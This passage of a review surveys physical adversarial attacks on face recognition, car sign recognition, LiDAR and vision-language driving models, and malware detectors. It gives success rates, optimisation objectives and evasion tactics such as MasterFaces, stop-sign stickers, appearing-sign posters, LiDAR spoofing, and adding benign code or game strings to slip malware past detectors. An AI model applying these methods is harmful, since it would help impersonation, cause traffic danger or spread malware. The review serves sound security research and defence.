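S(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A pattern that depends on sharp differences between single pixels blurs away at a normal distance from the camera, so the attacker prefers broad patches of colour. For C, the attacker can multiply each pixel's distances from all the printable colours, which gives zero if the pixel matches any of them. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from face recognition systems, add that the camera's noise, colour correction and compression weaken the pattern further. Attacks designed without a model of these steps are much less successful.

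### Printed eyeglass frames

Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter began this line of work in 2016 with *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed optimised patterns on wide eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5% of the face image, and three of them wore the frames in front of a camera. They had white-box access to the two networks they attacked, which they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people respectively, including the wearers.

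In dodging attacks, the networks misidentified every wearer in at least 80% of the pictures, and in all of the pictures for four of the six pairings of wearer and network. Impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100% of pictures. One network classified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his pictures, but in only about 48% when the researchers also required a high confidence score. With that requirement, two of the six impersonations failed in every picture.

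The experiment showed that a worn object could fool face recognition, but the conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the networks' weights, only three people took part, and each network had to choose from a short fixed list of people. Impersonation is harder against a system that compares a face with a stored list and applies a strict threshold. The frames also worked on networks that nobody had tampered with, whereas the glasses that some researchers have used as backdoor triggers depend on tampering.

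### A phone screen against a commercial camera

Recent tests have moved closer to systems that people use. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed a patch on a smartphone held near the mouth. Their attack, DiPA, only attempts dodging and assumes no knowledge of the target. They computed each patch on three open surrogate models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and relied on it transferring to a commercial face recognition camera.

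For each method, five volunteers each tried five personal patches five times, giving 125 trials. The camera failed to identify the person correctly in 56% of trials with the smoothness penalty and 48% without it, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same kind of screen. The smoothed version did better on the camera, although Leonenkova and colleagues had expected a screen to make smoothing less necessary. They report that the camera still recognised the person when the screen was black, white or randomly patterned, so covering the mouth doesn't seem to explain the effect, but they give no figures for this control.

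In another test, Face++, a commercial online service, gave similarity scores of 0.755 to 0.777 for the new patches and 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier ones. The differences are small, and without a threshold the scores don't show how often the service would have rejected the person. The camera result is stronger evidence, but it comes from one camera and five people.

### Painted faces

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, optimised stripes and chevrons that a person can paint on their face. They looked for a pattern that would work on every face (a universal perturbation) and adjusted only its colours, angle and width. They painted 20 participants and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint and some with a random pattern. They tested ten open models and no commercial service. They had computed the best pattern on one of the ten, TransFace,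 so the attack on the other nine was a transfer attack.

| Condition | Mean accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Real faces, no paint | 99.5% |
| Real faces, random pattern | 94.9% |
| Real faces, best optimised stripes | 82.8% |
| Real faces, best optimised chevrons | 80.2% |
| Same chevrons, added to photographs by an image generator | 26.2% |

The simulation greatly exaggerated the effect but ranked the patterns in the right order. The effect also varied widely between models. The chevrons cut one version of FaceNet, an older design, to 48.7%, but the most resistant model still reached 97.2%. TransFace kept 90.7%, even though the pattern was computed with full access to its weights. Several participants said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because phones use a strict threshold, which would help someone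 avoiding recognition, but they did not measure this.

### A reflection in front of the face

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects an image into the scene. The camera captures one person through the glass and another person's face reflected in it. The attack blends the two faces, so the attacker needs neither access to the model nor an optimised perturbation.

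The test used pictures of 100 people and five open models. ArcFace accepted 32.75% of the attacked video frames as somebody else, but most of these matched a third person who was in neither picture. Only 6.73% of frames matched the person in the reflection. The threshold was also very loose, with a false match rate of 5%. At 1%, ArcFace matched no frames to the intended person, and the highest impersonation rate for any model was 7.26%, on buffalo_l. Even a 1% false match rate is a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that Paik and Hwang treat as realistic.

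Fitzsimmons and Czajka also showed the original faces on a laptop screen instead of using a living person behind the glass. They justify this as easier to reproduce, but it is a serious problem for their claim that the attack also beats liveness detection. Their three detectors were already failing without the attack, passing as live 90% to 95% of the frames with no reflection, which were pictures of a screen. The detectors passed about 80% to 96% of the attacked frames.

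### MasterFaces: one face for many people

A MasterFace is an artificial face made to match as many different people as possible. The lists of numbers that represent real faces are spread unevenly, and a MasterFace targets regions that contain many people. Against modern systems, earlier versions did no better than a zero-effort impostor, who submits random faces. Paik and Hwang improved the attack by assuming that the attacker can buy access to the same commercial service that the target uses. From similarity scores between their own pictures, the attacker can work out how the service arranges faces, up to a rotation, which doesn't change which faces are close together. The attacker then picks a few points that cover as many faces as possible and generates a picture for each.

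At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, Paik and Hwang report gains of 2.03 to 8.17 times over the zero-effort impostor, though one result in their appendix reaches 8.27. The absolute chance of being accepted as a specific person remains small. The figures below are for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of photographs.

| System | Attempts | Random faces | MasterFaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
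| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 0.049% (1 in 2,041) | 0.143% (1 in 699) | 2.92 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 10 | 0.098% (1 in 1,020) | 0.199% (1 in 503) | 2.03 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 30 | 0.294% (1 in 340) | 0.817% (1 in 122) | 2.78 |
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.054% (1 in 1,852) | 0.441% (1 in 227) | 8.17 |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325% (1 in 308) | 1.685% (1 in 59) | 5.18 |

An intruder's chances rise quickly when a match with anyone enrolled is enough. If the chance of matching one person is ρ and N people are enrolled, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ, assuming that matches with different people are independent. For an office with 100 staff and 30 attempts, the Amazon figures give about 56% with MasterFaces and 26% with random faces. These results are for digital pictures sent straight to the matching software. An attacker at a real door would also have to get the picture past a camera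 and any liveness check, which Paik and Hwang did not test.

A MasterFace isn't an adversarial example as defined here, because there is no original input to alter. The attacker first chooses a face embedding and then generates a face to fit it. Unlike random noise that a digit classifier labels as a digit, a MasterFace has a correct answer, which is that it matches nobody enrolled. It is still an attack on a trained, unmodified model at deployment, and it enables impersonation. Calling it an adversarial example would stretch the term to cover any input designed to cause an error. That may be reasonable in a security policy, but it leaves out the comparison with an unaltered input on which robust accuracy depends.

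### What fraudsters have used

Recorded attempts to fool ID.me, a company that checks identities for US government agencies, did not involve optimised patterns like those in these experiments. Vassilev and colleagues describe such attempts as real-world evasion attacks. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its face check by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures and videos of others. Many were trying to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to pass the check with fake driving licences.

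*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack in which someone hides their own face and wears a T-shirt printed with the victim's. Two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of such attempts. The software correctly matches the printed face to the victim, but the system wrongly treats the match as evidence that the victim is present. A stricter matching threshold would hardly help, because a good photograph of the victim resembles the victim.

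The ID.me cases suggest that a developer should deal with photographs, masks and deepfakes before adversarial patterns. They don't prove that nobody uses such patterns, because a successful impostor leaves no obvious record and an investigator may not recognise an odd pair of glasses as an attack.

### Liveness checks and other defences

Presentation attack detection, often called liveness detection, tries to verify that the camera is seeing a real, undisguised person. The international standard's definition of a presentation attack covers anything shown to the sensor to interfere with the system, so it includes adversarial glasses as well as masks and photographs. Some detectors analyse texture, such as the patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen. Others measure depth or infrared light, or ask the person to blink or turn their head.

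Detectors generalise poorly to attacks absent from their training data. Five existing methods struggled with the T-shirts, and the best missed about 12.5% of attacks when its threshold was set to reject the same share of genuine users. Ibsen and colleagues instead compared the position of the face with that of the body, since a face at chest height is suspicious whatever its texture. This check separated all 1,608 attacks from 152 genuine presentations, though it would miss a picture held in front of the attacker's own head. Wei and colleagues describe 3D-printed adversarial masks that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access control systems.

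Limiting attempts and setting stricter thresholds both reduce impersonation. In the Amazon test, allowing 5 attempts rather than 30 cut the chance of a successful MasterFace impersonation from 0.817% to 0.143%. Paik and Hwang also suggest adding random noise to the scores that a commercial service returns, but they have not tested how much noise would be needed or how much it would degrade the service for honest customers.

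The success of an attack also depends on the matching model. In the reflection test, MagFace accepted only 0.55% of attacked frames at the 5% threshold, but it rejected 14.81% of genuine pictures. At an attended gate, a guard who can see a phone held to someone's mouth or a painted face may be a more useful defence.

### Avoiding surveillance

Dodging methods also help people who want to avoid being tracked. Borsukiewicz and colleagues present their face paint as protection for people at legal protests and at civil or military parades, and the Luxembourg Army funded the work. Other tools alter photographs before someone posts them online, so that a company that collects them can't easily link them to a name. Both approaches use the same mathematics as an attack, but the person causing the error is the one whose face the system would otherwise identify.

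People who rely on such methods have a harder task than laboratory volunteers. They must choose the pattern without knowing which model will process the picture, and nobody tells them if it fails. Someone can also keep the photograph and run a better model on it years later. Based on the measured results, the best face paint would leave most people recognisable to most of the models. Surveillance systems can also use body shape and gait. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity.

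## Adversarial examples against driving systems

Someone who wants to fool a car's camera can change only the scene in front of it, and the camera is moving. It may first record a stop sign as a small blur 50 metres away, then photograph it from many distances and angles within a few seconds, so a pattern that works in one image may fail in the next.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by averaging the loss over many views of the same sign, as attackers also do for worn patterns. Their attack solves

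minimise over δ: a‖M·δ‖ + C(δ) + average over i of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t).

Here t is the target label, and xᵢ is a picture of the sign under one set of conditions. M is a mask that is zero everywhere except where the stickers will go. Tᵢ turns, shrinks or tilts the pattern to match the sign in picture i. C is the printing penalty used for the eyeglass frames, and a is the weight on the pattern's size.

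Averaging over many views largely cancels out details that help the attack in one view and hurt it in another. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, then added cropped, brightened and warped copies of the photos. They argued that computer-made variations alone could miss physical effects.

To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first optimised a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated in the areas where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then used a mask shaped like graffiti to confine the pattern to those areas, and ran the optimisation again.

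Eykholt et al. (2018) tested a sticker attack in the white-box setting on two classifiers they had trained themselves. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory pictures and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. Stickers fooled the other classifier in 80% of stationary conditions and 87.5% of video frames.

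These classifiers received a picture already cropped to the sign, but a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites it as evidence that the leading detectors resisted the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool YOLO, a widely used detector.

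### Hiding a sign and making one appear

An attacker can try to make a detector miss a real sign or report a false one. In a hiding attack, the attacker usually puts stickers on the sign, which requires physical access to it. An appearing attack uses a pattern that the detector reports as a sign but people don't take for one, and the attacker can put it on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. A car that misses a stop sign could enter a junction without stopping, while a car that detects a false stop sign or a very low false speed limit could brake in fast traffic.

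Researchers usually measure both by a model-level success rate, the share of video frames in which the detector is wrong. A system-level rate measures whether the car's whole sign-recognition system produces the wrong result, which also depends on how the software combines the frames.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not disclose which four, but all are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave five functions to attack.

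The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests: RP₂, SIB and FTE. RP₂ is the detector version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. They ran each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns to test against each function and 30 combinations in all. For each combination, a driver passed the sign three times at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon, and the attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without an attack, every car displayed the sign every time.

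| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 0 of 2 patterns | 1 of 2 patterns | 0 of 6 combinations |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 patterns | 1 of 2 patterns | 0 of 6 combinations |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 patterns | 0 of 2 patterns | 0 of 6 combinations |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two patterns that worked did so in all three runs, so a driver of car 2 could not have relied on the car to show a stop sign marked with either pattern. FTE had the highest published transfer rate and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

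Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the failures. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

The sample is small, however. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them. The low test speed may also have made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the camera had far more chances to detect the sign than it would on a normal road.

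### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds.

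With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability pᵢ at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

hiding succeeds overall with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

appearing succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

Suppose there are ten such moments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The hiding attack's success rate is nine times as high at the model level, but the appearing attack succeeds almost twice as often at the system level.

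The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the system needs to store a detection. At 25 mph and a distance of 30 metres, a storage time of about 0.27 seconds gives ten moments. Wang and colleagues know only that one second is enough to store a detection, so they illustrate the formulas with two to five moments. With five moments and a 50% chance of success at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%.

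They then measured the three hiding attacks outdoors at up to 30 metres. They calculated the system-level rates, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | White-box, share of frames | White-box, system level | Transfer, share of frames | Transfer, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
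| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂ does badly because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a system with memory would probably store the sign. It hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres. The SIB method also has an appearing version, for which the same calculation gives 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% when transferred.

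The assumption of independence is doubtful. Successive frames show the same pattern in nearly the same light, so an attack that fails in one is likely to fail in the next. If the outcomes always matched, the two attacks in the ten-moment example would keep their original rates of 90% and 10%. In the tests on real cars, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which fits fixed differences between systems better than independent chance on each run.

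Memory also can't fully explain the failures on the car-park roof. All six patterns failed against car 1, which had no lasting memory, and car 2, which had one, was the only car that any pattern fooled. Poor transfer from the surrogate detectors is the simpler explanation for the failures against car 1, and it may account for many of the others too.

The success of an attack that makes the system mistake one sign for another, as the original stickers did, would depend on whether the system keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones. Wang and colleagues did not answer this question.

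### DiffSign and the 97% result

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that makes driving systems detect false signs, and reports 97% success on two commercial cars. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce a picture from a description, such as a stop sign with a ghost in place of the word. It then adjusts the generator's starting noise and part of its text input until a surrogate detector detects the chosen sign. A separate loss term keeps the picture close to the description, so that the word "STOP" doesn't reappear.

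They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square. They showed one car a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared on the car's display. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, as Wang and colleagues had recommended, so that one success could not carry over into the next run.

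The type of attack could account for much of the gap between 6.67% and 97%. An appearing attack has to work only once, so a 30% chance at each of ten independent moments gives it about a 97% chance overall. Wang and colleagues calculate that switching from the hiding to the appearing version of SIB raises transferred success from 12.4% to 64.2%. The test protocol also favours appearing attacks, because it counts one recognition at any point in the drive as a success. That is a fair measure of the danger, since one false reading is enough to put the wrong sign on the display.

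The patterns also seem to transfer better. In a digital test with eight open detectors, DiffSign's false stop signs worked in 82.7% of images on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's. SIB reached 98.6% on the detector it was made for and 20.4% or less on the rest. Ma and colleagues didn't report trying an older appearing attack on the two cars, which would have shown how much of the 97% came from the new design. The cars and signs also differed from those in the earlier study, so the difference between the two studies' percentages doesn't measure progress.

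Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign in the pictures. About 21% said yes for DiffSign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. In a related test, removing the word from a stop sign cut people's recognition of it to 19%, while the detector still detected a stop sign in 82% of images. Detectors therefore rely on the word much less than people do.

The defences that Ma and colleagues tried involved a trade-off between stopping DiffSign and detecting genuine signs. NutNet, which removes unusual patches, lowered DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the sign detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections, but DiffSign still succeeded 83% of the time.

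### False points in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR sensor that detects a laser pulse 100 nanoseconds after firing registers an object 15 metres away, whether the pulse bounced off a car or came from an attacker's roadside laser. An attacker can time pulses to add points that form a phantom vehicle, or flood part of the scan with rapid pulses to stop the sensor from recording a real one.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such attacks, tests nine detectors on recorded drives from Waymo, a robotaxi company, with simulated interference. To make a phantom, it copies the points recorded from a real vehicle, usually 100 to 1,000, into another scene and removes any that a nearer object would block. To hide a target, it deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a slice of the scan around it, a range based on rates from earlier hardware tests.

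In the hardest setting with a stationary phantom, the detectors reported the phantom vehicle in 32% to 54% of cases. When the benchmark deleted every point in a slice 20 degrees wide, the detectors missed the real vehicle in 94% to 100% of cases. The removal figures count only frames in which the simulated attack was active, so they overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. Zhang and colleagues have not checked the results with spoofing hardware.

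Detectors that better resisted removal attacks tended to accept phantoms more readily. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method, in which developers create more examples by pasting recorded objects into other scenes. This closely resembles the phantom attack and may teach a detector to accept objects that don't belong in the scene. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same detectors without pasted objects. Zhang and colleagues instead added a memory module to one detector, which made removal slightly less effective and most phantom attacks slightly more effective.

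Unlike the sign-recognition systems, the LiDAR detectors that use several frames relied mostly on the latest one. For a detector with a 32-frame window, the success rate of removal attacks fell from about 85% to 10% as soon as one clean frame arrived, although the other 31 frames were still corrupted.

These attacks only partly fit the definition of an adversarial example. The false points copy the pattern a real car produces in the sensor's data, so a detector that reports a car has interpreted that data correctly, as the face-matching software did with the printed T-shirts. Training a network to withstand small perturbations would do little to stop these attacks. The system needs either a sensor that rejects false pulses or evidence from another source to check the scan against.

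### What combining sensors protects

Many driving systems use sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, LiDAR and radar. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. They distinguish early fusion, which merges the raw data before a network analyses it, from late fusion, which compares the objects that each sensor's own software has found. They found that few of the studies attack fusion, although manufacturers rely on it for safety.

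The benefit of late fusion depends on how it resolves disagreements between sensors. If the system accepts an object only when both the camera and the LiDAR detect it, an attacker has to fool both to create a phantom but only one to hide a real car. If detection by either sensor is enough, hiding a car becomes harder and creating a phantom becomes easier. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has to fool two for either attack. Khan and colleagues also simulated a combined attack with an infrared laser and LiDAR spoofing, and report that a fusion system accepted the resulting phantoms with high confidence.

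A system with a camera won't necessarily use it to correct LiDAR errors. LoGoNet, one of the nine ATLAS detectors, combines the two sensors. Although the attacker interfered only with the LiDAR, LoGoNet still detected up to 37% of phantoms as real objects and missed every target in the worst removal setting. This is only one model, so the result may not apply to sensor fusion in general.

Extra sensors help even less with road signs, because radar can't read a printed number and LiDAR is poorly suited to it. A map that stores speed limits could provide a check, but it would be wrong at temporary roadworks. Wang and colleagues found 13 major brands that offer camera-based sign recognition in the United States, and for 12 of them they found no evidence that the system uses any other source.

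### Patches against vision-language driving models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, to describe the scene and recommend an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. They put one patch on a bus shelter near a crossing that a pedestrian was using, and another on a billboard beside a motorway with a concrete barrier on the right.

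The attacker needs only the model's text output. A language encoder converts the model's answer and a target sentence, such as one advising the driver to accelerate because the road is clear, into vectors. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The attacker estimates the gradient of this loss by testing random changes to the patch. This took about 6,000 queries per patch.

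With the patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The pedestrian appeared in 21.2% of Dolphins' descriptions with the patch and 92.3% without it. The errors typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, at half-second intervals, so requiring the same output across a few consecutive frames would not have removed them.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) found that patches made for one vision-language driving model kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others tested. Models with similar image encoders shared more weaknesses.

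These tests all ran in a simulator. The patches were optimised to withstand shifts of only five pixels and brightness changes of 10%, far less than an outdoor poster would face. The face-paint study found that an attack can look much stronger in simulation than the same pattern does on a real face. The success rates count unsafe recommendations, which a separate emergency-braking system might override.

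### From the display to the road

None of these experiments was a malicious attack on a public road. Wang and colleagues kept their patterns out of sight of passing traffic and reported their findings to the manufacturers. Someone who only wants to cause a crash at a junction can steal or cover the stop sign, which also misleads human drivers. An adversarial pattern would be more useful to an attacker who wants to affect only automated cars.

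In both commercial studies, the researchers judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, where a driver could ignore a false one. The danger is greater if the car acts on the sign without the driver. Ma and colleagues tested this in simulation, where DiffSign made an automated car stop in all ten runs and older attacks that make false signs appear never did. The car's detector picked up SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

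## Adversarial examples against malware detectors

Malware writers can change any byte of the file that a detector scans, whereas someone attacking a driving system can change only the scene in front of the camera. But the altered file must still run and do its harmful work. Changing one byte in the wrong place can stop a program from starting, while adding a large block of unused text may not affect it. A limit on the size of the change works fairly well for photographs, but for malware it would allow some changes that break the program and forbid others that leave it working.

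Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, add that nobody judges whether a file is malicious by its appearance. A file that still does its damage after an attacker changes 1,000 bytes is still malware, and the change is no more obvious than a change of 10 bytes. They still count altered bytes, because a model that fails after a few changes is clearly fragile and because the count lets them compare defences.

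### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) replaces the size limit with constraints on the program itself. It distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the detector computes from those objects. A function φ turns a program z into its features x = φ(z).

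For an image, an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels and change them directly. For software, the feature map φ usually has no inverse and no gradient. An attacker can calculate a change in feature space, such as one more permission and two fewer network calls, without learning how to write a program with those features, and there may be no such program.

The attacker therefore looks for a sequence of transformations T that gives the altered program T(z) a harmless score, subject to four constraints:

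- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, for example adding code but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: the program must still behave as intended. No general procedure can prove that two programs are equivalent, so attackers rely on tests.
- Plausibility: the result must look like a genuine program to an analyst who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that the defender does before the scan, such as deleting unused code.

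Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker had no wish to change. Added code may need extra libraries or permissions, for instance. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt the attack.

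They also prove that a working adversarial program can exist only if an attack succeeds in feature space under the corresponding limits. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, as with pixels, but this is rarely possible with software. A feature-space test can therefore rule out an attack if its limits cover everything the attacker can do, but it can't show that an attack is practical.

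### A detector with four features

Suppose a detector counts four things in a file, multiplies each count by a weight, and blocks the file if the results add up to more than zero. The file is ransomware, which encrypts the victim's data and displays a demand for payment. Its author can add help text and components from well-known programs to the file, but can't remove anything.

| Feature | Weight | Original file | Planned change | Actual result |
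|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that encrypt files | +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections to unfamiliar servers | +2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pages of help text | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Components from well-known programs | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | 5 | −1 | 5 |

An attack that ignored the constraints would set the first two counts to zero, which would make the file pass but also make it useless as ransomware. Adding three components instead would lower the score to −1 if nothing else changed. But if each component connects to its maker's update server, the second count rises by three and the score stays at 5.

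Six pages of help text would lower the score to −1 without this side effect. The score returns to 5 if the defender scans the file after deleting text that the program never displays.

### From raw bytes to working Android apps

Early attacks often met only some of these constraints. In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, by adding bytes at the end of the file, where they did not affect the program. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could remove such redundant bytes before the scan. Grosse and colleagues had earlier added entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components, but a check for unused permissions could expose the added entries. Another Android attack moved code around and broke most of the apps it altered.

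Pierazzi and colleagues tried to meet all four constraints at once. They attacked DREBIN, a linear Android detector that records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and components, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They knew both detectors' weights.

Researchers took pieces of working code from harmless apps and measured the features each piece added, including side effects. They then added pieces to a malicious app until the detector classified it as harmless, and arranged for the added code never to run. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious.

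The attack succeeded against both DREBIN and the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, on every app that the software managed to alter without crashing. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but this hardly mattered because one piece of code can add many features. The hardening also reduced detection of unaltered malware. Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps, while Sec-SVM caught 4,108.

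The 100% success rate applies to detectors that examine an app without running it. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps still worked by installing and starting them on an emulator, but this test can't confirm that every malicious function survived. To protect those functions, they only added code and kept the added code from running.

Other detectors record the system functions that a program calls while it runs, so code that never runs can't influence them. *Tarallo* (2025) describes white-box attacks on these behavioural detectors. A feature-space solution may require functions that the original malware cannot use, and the same program may behave differently between runs. In the experiments, these constraints made the attack somewhat less effective but did not stop it.

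Attackers may also be able to reuse what they learn from one file on the next. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose harmless code, so that a program learns a general strategy by trial and error rather than solving the problem separately for each file.

### The universal bypass of Cylance's detector

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built on a neural network. Skylight's researchers studied how the product extracted and weighed features, and found a strong bias in favour of a particular video game. They added text strings from the game to malicious files, without rewriting the malware. According to the account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of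 a larger sample of 384.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice of the flaw, gives two success rates for the bypass: about 85% according to the researchers and 50% according to Cylance. Even the lower rate would be serious, because the list of strings was a universal perturbation, which an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could apply to one file after another.

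Cylance released a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said this fully solved the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks. It also considered the model's over-reliance on particular details a common weakness of machine learning, although Cylance had made some uncommon design choices so that the model could whitelist approved programs.

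### A weak link in Gmail

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, attacked the system that scans Gmail attachments. Running every specialised scanner on every file would take too much computation, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then uses classifiers to choose which scanner to run. One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, Gmail may never send it to the PDF scanner, which is much harder to fool.

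Google had published Magika's weights and used the same ones in Gmail, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify files in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that altered malware could pass the whole system, assuming it was new enough to pass the first check. This second test was a proof of concept and did not measure how often malware would reach an inbox. The 90% rate applies only to Magika.

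They then developed a defended version that relies on keeping some information secret from the attacker, as a cryptographic system relies on a secret key. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker needed 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defended version. Google says Magika sends 11% more files to specialised scanners than the earlier rules did, so removing it would not obviously have made users safer.

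### What real attackers do

The Cylance and Gmail attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but a study of a commercial phishing detector shows methods used by criminals. The detector uses several models to recognise web pages that imitate known brands to steal passwords or other data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it marked 4,600 samples as uncertain and sent them to analysts, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The criminals had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

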